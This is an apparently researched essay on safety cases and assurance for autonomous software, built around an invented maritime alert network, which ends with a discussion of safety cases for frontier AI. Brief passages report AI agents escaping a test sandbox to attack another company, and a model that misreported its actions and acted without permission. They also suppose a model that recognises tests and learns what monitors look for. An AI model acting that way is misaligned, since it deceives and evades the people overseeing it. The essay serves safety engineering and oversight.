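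Their framework divides an autonomous system into three layers, so that regulators can set different requirements for each. The *reactions* layer responds quickly to events, the *rules* layer applies explicit rules, and the *principles* layer decides what to do when the rules conflict or don't fit. In the ship-watching network, the reactions layer would update a track when a new report arrives. The rules layer would send an alert only if the agent believes that a sighting is corroborated. If the agent had reached its daily maximum of twenty alerts and then found signs that a ship was sinking, the principles layer would decide whether to exceed the maximum.

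The reaction, rule and principle layers need different evidence. Engineers can test the reactions against recorded data and model check the rules. Principles are harder to verify because somebody must first decide what a good decision is, and Fisher and colleagues leave that question to others. Fisher and colleagues also want regulators to consider why a system acted. A car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit needs a different correction from one that speeds to avoid an accident. For an agent built on a language model, the reason it acted may not be available.

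The three layers do not require a system to have a physical body, but the most sophisticated case studies, out of seven domains, come from fields such as robotics, medical equipment and cars. Fisher and colleagues also focus on safety-critical actions, which they define by loss of life and serious damage to property or the environment. Like IEC 61508, the framework therefore has a gap for harms such as a lost loan or a ruined reputation.

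Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it wasn't possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that verification tools could check. Language models can now draft such specifications, as one did for He and colleagues' monitor. But an independent certifier would have to check the translation as well as the proof.

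## Which safety arguments from physical systems still hold?

A certifier who accepts a proof and the translation behind it must still decide whether the whole system is safe enough to use. For machines, engineers often support that decision by arguing, for instance, that the machine can always stop or that its motor is too weak to hurt anyone. Each argument depends on a physical premise that may be false for software.

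### How engineers build a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim and connects it to evidence through an argument that holds only under stated assumptions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments", so a good one should be specific enough for critics to challenge.

The main claim for the ship-watching network might be that it is acceptably safe when it uses its three feeds to advise one analyst about one sea area. That claim is too broad to test, so the engineers divide it into narrower ones. The table shows an invented example.

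| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No alert stays open for more than ten minutes after the fusion node withdraws the evidence for it |
| Argument | The fusion node reports every withdrawal, the agent then closes the alert, and the display removes it |
| Evidence | A model check of the agent, 5,000 replayed withdrawals, and records of message delays |
| Assumptions | Messages between the programs take less than a minute, and the analyst doesn't work from a printed list |

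The safety argument ends at the analyst's screen, but the port's booking system keeps its own copy of the open alerts, so a cleared ship could still wait offshore even if all this evidence is sound. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes choosing where the argument ends as drawing a *system boundary*. Engineers who draw it too tightly overlook risks they are responsible for, while those who draw it too widely have to answer for things they can't control. A vehicle's bodywork suggests where to start drawing, but the network's engineers have only a list of connections, which other people can extend.

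### Finding hazards when nothing moves

Analysts use *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas set out in their *STPA Handbook* (2018), to identify which actions would be unsafe and in what circumstances. Many other methods of hazard analysis focus on which part could break and what would happen next. They miss much of what can go wrong in software, where every program may work as designed and the combination still does harm. The Department of Defense test guidebook that excludes decision aids has a section on STPA, although the method doesn't depend on physical movement.

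It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, and the states of the system (the hazards) that could lead to them.
2. Draw who controls what, and what information comes back.
3. For each control action, ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

For the network, the losses might be a drowning, an innocent crew losing its berth or its freedom, and smuggled weapons coming ashore. One hazard, a mismatch between the open alerts and the ships that need the coastguard's attention, could lead to all three. Strictly, an alert is information for the analyst, who decides what to do, rather than a control action. But the same questions apply to it, because a wrong picture of the sea leads her to give wrong orders.

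| Unsafe output | When it does harm | How it could happen although no program breaks down | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert not given | A ship without power, and so without a transponder signal, drifts towards rocks | Every new detection restarts the agent's forty-minute wait | Count the wait from the first detection |
| Alert given wrongly | The only patrol boat leaves to inspect an innocent trawler | A data company resells one report under a second number | Confirm a sighting only if the origin of both reports is known |
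| Alert given too late | A smuggler unloads before the boat arrives | The agent waits an hour for the port registry to answer | After ten minutes, send the alert without the document |
| Alert left standing too long | A port keeps refusing a ship that the evidence has cleared | The fusion node withdraws its evidence, but the agent has no plan for closing an alert | Close the alert everywhere within ten minutes |

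The requirements conflict. An agent that stops waiting for the port document will be late less often but wrong more often, because some documents would have cleared the ship. STPA reveals this conflict but gives no probabilities for resolving it. STPA also depends on the drawing in step 2. Engineers who didn't know that the port reads the alerts would probably have missed the example in the last row.

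### "It can stop safely"

If a pipe bursts on a train with air brakes, the loss of pressure applies the brakes. Engineers call a design *fail-safe* if the failure of a part automatically puts the machine in a state where it can do little harm. The safety argument for such a design assumes that this state exists. Most trains have one because they can stop on the track, but an aircraft can't safely stop in flight.

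Some software has a safe state too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes guidelines for reinforcement-learning training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that one recommendation is a priority alert that contacts a person on call and can automatically pause the run. Pausing a run delays the company's work and costs it money, but nobody outside is waiting for its output. The safe-state argument therefore holds for training runs, as long as the model hasn't already started something elsewhere that continues without it.

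Stopping is less safe for a system that is partway through a task. If the network shuts down after placing a hold on a ship, the hold remains. A trading program that stops may leave its owner with unwanted shares.

For a warning network, stopping is one of the hazards in the table, because the analyst sees the same empty screen as on a quiet night. The engineers can apply the same principle as in the train and treat a loss of signal as danger. The agent sends the display a signal every minute, and the display turns red if two in a row fail to arrive.

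That catches a crash, but not an agent that keeps running normally after its satellite feed starts to deliver empty files. To catch this, a separate program could insert a fake dark ship into the feed once an hour, check that an alert comes out, and remove the alert before the analyst sees it. If the network has an hour to raise each alert, she learns of a total failure within two hours. The test adds a small hazard, since she could send a boat to empty water if a fake ship reached her screen.

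Detecting a failure doesn't settle what to do next. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects a car's brakes getting weaker. The monitor alone can't determine whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions, and they call finding and verifying the right fallback "non-trivial". The claim that the network can stop safely is therefore false as it stands. The engineers can truthfully claim only that it can't stop for long without someone noticing, and somebody still has to watch the sea in the meantime.

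### "Its force and speed are bounded"

A robot arm with a weak motor can't crush a hand, even if every line of its code is wrong, because the motor limits the arm's force.

The software counterparts of physical limits are limits on rates, budgets and permissions, such as twenty alerts a day, 1,000 euros a month, or write access to a single database. People write and configure these limits, which may share a computer, a password or a programming error with the agent they are supposed to restrain.

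Unlike a motor's physical limits, a software limit can weaken as the agent becomes more capable, because the agent may find a way round it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face from a test environment that was supposed to contain them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now restricts what a model may do inside the sandbox, runs the work in a virtual machine to isolate it from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out. These attempts are good evidence about today's models, but OpenAI has to repeat them for each stronger model.

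A second difference is that slowing a moving robot generally reduces injury, since halving its speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. But cutting the network's alerts from forty a day to twenty doesn't reduce the maximum harm a single alert can cause. Limits per agent also add up, so a hundred copies with 1,000 euros each can spend 100,000 euros.

The argument is strongest where something outside the system enforces the limit. If the network buys its images from a prepaid account holding 1,000 euros, and can't top it up or buy on credit, it can't spend more even if all its software fails. Engineers can sometimes add a physical limit too. A one-way data link has a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so no program can send anything back along it. With such measures, the argument still holds for money, data volume and reach, but not for the meaning of what the network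 writes, because no physical quantity limits how wrong a sentence can be.

### "Redundant units fail independently"

Suppose a ship has two pumps, each of which fails on one voyage in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on one voyage in a million. Independence is a fair assumption for worn bearings, though a flood could stop both pumps at once. Two copies of a program don't wear out, but they contain the same faults and fail on the same inputs. The second copy therefore protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the code.

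Engineers have therefore tried giving one specification to several teams. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, tested whether the resulting programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It also reported 240 intermediate yes-or-no results, and an error in any of its 241 answers counted as a failure. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs.

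Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures would have produced about 127. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once. The students all worked on the same problem, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere, but the result shows that developing programs separately doesn't guarantee that they'll fail independently.

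Eckhardt and Lee had explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Let θ(x) be the chance that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on input x. For two such programs and a random input, the chance that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, and in practice some inputs are hard for every program. Suppose 99% of ships never cause an error, while half of all programs misjudge each of the remaining 1%. A program then fails on 0.5% of ships on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of ships, but they actually do so on 0.25%, a hundred times as often.

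Language models may be more alike than student programs, because developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself.

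The 60% measures how often two wrong answers match, so that comparing them reveals nothing. It isn't the chance that a second model fails when the first does. The network is even worse off if it asks two models whether a ship is suspicious, yes or no, because that question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong models always agree.

Without independence, the engineers also need far more tests. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 tests of each model without a failure would support a failure rate of one in a thousand for each. If the failures were independent, multiplying the rates would give one in a million for both models failing together. If they aren't, the engineers need about three million tests of the pair. They shouldn't assume that two language models fail independently. A language model and a fixed rule, such as the one about six hours of silence, are more likely to fail on different ships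 from each other, but the engineers have to measure that too.

### "It has been proven in use"

A long record of safe operation is good evidence if the system and its operating conditions haven't changed and people would have noticed any failures. Even for machines, such a record can make people careless. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that many of those involved had assumed an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway".

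Software accumulates operating hours much faster. A thousand copies of a program together run for nearly nine million hours in a year. But each update resets the count. If the supplier of the network's language model replaces it every six weeks, a thousand copies run for only about a million hours between replacements. If none of them fails in that time, the engineers can claim a failure rate of at most three per million hours, but only for the version that is about to be replaced.

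Recent evidence is against assuming that a new version is at least as safe as the old one. OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes an interview in which the company's head of safety systems said that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI found these problems by testing the new model and could not have found them from the old model's record.

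A good safety record can also stop applying when a system is put to new uses. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions. Using the model revealed faults quickly, but this does not prove that none remain.

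The argument can still cover the parts that don't change. If the fusion node, the monitor and the display stay the same for three years while the language model changes every six weeks, the record of those three parts remains useful, provided the new model doesn't feed them new kinds of input. The Department of Defense lists *code isolation*, which separates critical from noncritical software, among its best practices. Similar isolation would make it easier to justify treating the unchanged parts separately from the new model.

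Engineers also need to know which claims an update affects. Leahy and colleagues point to *dynamic assurance cases*, which link requirements to the parts of a system that may change after it goes into use. If engineers replaced the language model, the assurance case would flag every claim that relies on tests of the old one. The researchers also imagine a system that reruns its own tests and updates its own verification, but note that someone would have to verify the program that does this.

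For a warning network, the hardest condition to meet is that failures get noticed. Passengers notice a vehicle crash, but if the network misses a smuggler, the coastguard may never find out, and the trace will show nothing unusual. Millions of hours of operation without a known missed ship are therefore weak evidence about missed ships. The same hours are much better evidence about software crashes and late messages, which the trace does show.

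### "A person can override it"

An emergency stop button is useful only if somebody sees the danger, understands it and reaches the button in time. A stop button for software is usually simple to build, but it is harder to ensure that somebody understands the danger and has time to press it.

Suppose a ship will reach port in two hours. The network takes up to an hour to raise an alert, the analyst needs 20 minutes to check it, and the patrol boat needs 50 minutes to reach the ship. The total is up to 130 minutes, so the boat may be ten minutes late. The analyst can meet the deadline by passing the alert on unchecked, but then she no longer acts as a safeguard.

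OpenAI has published comparable time limits for stopping its own models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors.

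The rule sensibly defaults to a pause when there is doubt. But the two periods add up to an hour, and Knight Capital's accident took 45 minutes. An hour's delay may be acceptable for a training run with no internet connection, but it is far too long for a program that trades shares or can delete a company's files. For those programs, an automatic monitor has to act, and people can only review what it did.

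The person also needs evidence that doesn't come from the system. A user who decides whether to stop GPT-6.1 Astra by asking it what it has done may be relying on a false report. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, for example in accounts where each record can be written only once. The analyst needs the same protection for the source records behind each alert.

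In the trial of the long-running model, the monitor could pause a session and alert the user, who could let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the missed ones to be minor. The replay doesn't show how well users decide once a session has paused, and research on automation bias suggests some would click "continue" too readily.

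The argument that a person can override the system is still a good one for slow processes that leave an independent record. A developer who relies on it should measure how long people take to respond and how often they decide correctly, just as a carmaker measures braking distance.

### How developers argue that advanced AI is safe

Since 2024, researchers have tried to write safety cases for the most capable AI models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four categories. The comparison with machines in the last column does not come from the paper.

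| Category | What the developer argues | Nearest argument for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause a catastrophe | Its force is bounded |
| Control | Measures around the system would prevent one | It can stop, or a person can override it |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but won't | None, since a motor doesn't choose what to do |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe | An expert inspector has approved it |

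The easiest argument to make was inability, that a system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers of current systems could test for dangerous capabilities and show that their systems lacked them. Developers of much more capable systems would have to argue that their safeguards work, or that the system won't use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise wrote that capability evaluations were enough for severe risks such as an irreversible loss of human control, because existing models weren't capable enough to pose them.

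For hacking, at least one developer has had to move on from inability. OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, the top level in its own framework. Its September proposal relies mostly on arguments about control and trustworthiness. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the proposal, describes how a case would be made and reviewed:

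1. Before starting or continuing a run, the training team documents how it has trained the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Another team member writes a *dissent report*, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
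4. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.
5. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, a prepared plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect at once.

The dissent report directly addresses what went wrong with the Nimrod, where people who already believed the aircraft was safe set out to document that it was. It would address this better if the dissenter came from outside the company. The proposal covers only reinforcement-learning training, not the use of models inside or outside OpenAI.

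In November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model is used internally and again before it is released to the public. It also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims Apollo will assess: that training didn't reward this behavior, that tough tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

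The second and third of the four claims depend heavily on the fourth, because the lack of observed attempts is weak evidence unless an attempt would have been visible. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be left out of the published reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. According to thezvi, the arrangement also falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

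The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers have begun to explore documentation inspired by safety cases. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that capabilities have outpaced several risk management practices, particularly because risks now appear during development.

### Can the case be sound if nobody understands the failures?

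Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. He argues that reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under strong pressure to let development continue. He expects companies to carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval". Long reaches a similar conclusion from inside safety engineering, arguing that applying its methods to highly capable AI runs into unsolved scientific questions about what agents are and how they work.

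Westover also argues that danger would remain even if reviewers could identify every dangerous release. Others could steal a company's methods and build the dangerous model themselves, and a company that plans to stop only when its safety case fails leaves little margin for error. He would restrict the use of new models in AI research now, while people develop a science of risk assessment.

The developers concede part of this. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November, the day Westover's essay appeared, the company proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers can show sufficient safeguards. The company warned that even a system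 designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. This proposal is closer to the critics' position, but somebody would still have to judge a safety case to decide whether the safeguards were sufficient to raise the limit.

OpenAI's main technical reply is that it uses several layers of safeguards and expects the others to help if one fails. How much they help depends on whether the layers fail independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson's experiment undermined for separately written programs. A model that recognises tests could pass the alignment evaluations and also work out what the monitors look for, so one ability would weaken two layers. The reply would be more convincing with measurements of how often the layers fail together.

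A more modest defence is that trying to write a safety case is useful even if the attempt fails, because the gaps show where not to proceed. thezvi roughly holds this view. He doubts that following all of OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, but thinks it would be far better than present practice. It is unclear whether a company will stop when it finds a gap. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but after tests had shown it to be worse than its predecessor. Stopping would be harder if the safety argument were unconvincing but there were no bad test results.

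The objection is weaker against a system like the ship-watching network, because its engineers understand most of its parts and can design around the one they don't, the language model. They can assume the model might produce any output and argue that the monitor still blocks every hold the analyst hasn't authorised, without needing to explain why the model fails. They can't argue this way about the wording of an alert, because they can't list the acceptable outputs. For that they have to rely on tests, samples that experienced analysts have judged, and records that let the analyst check an alert herself.
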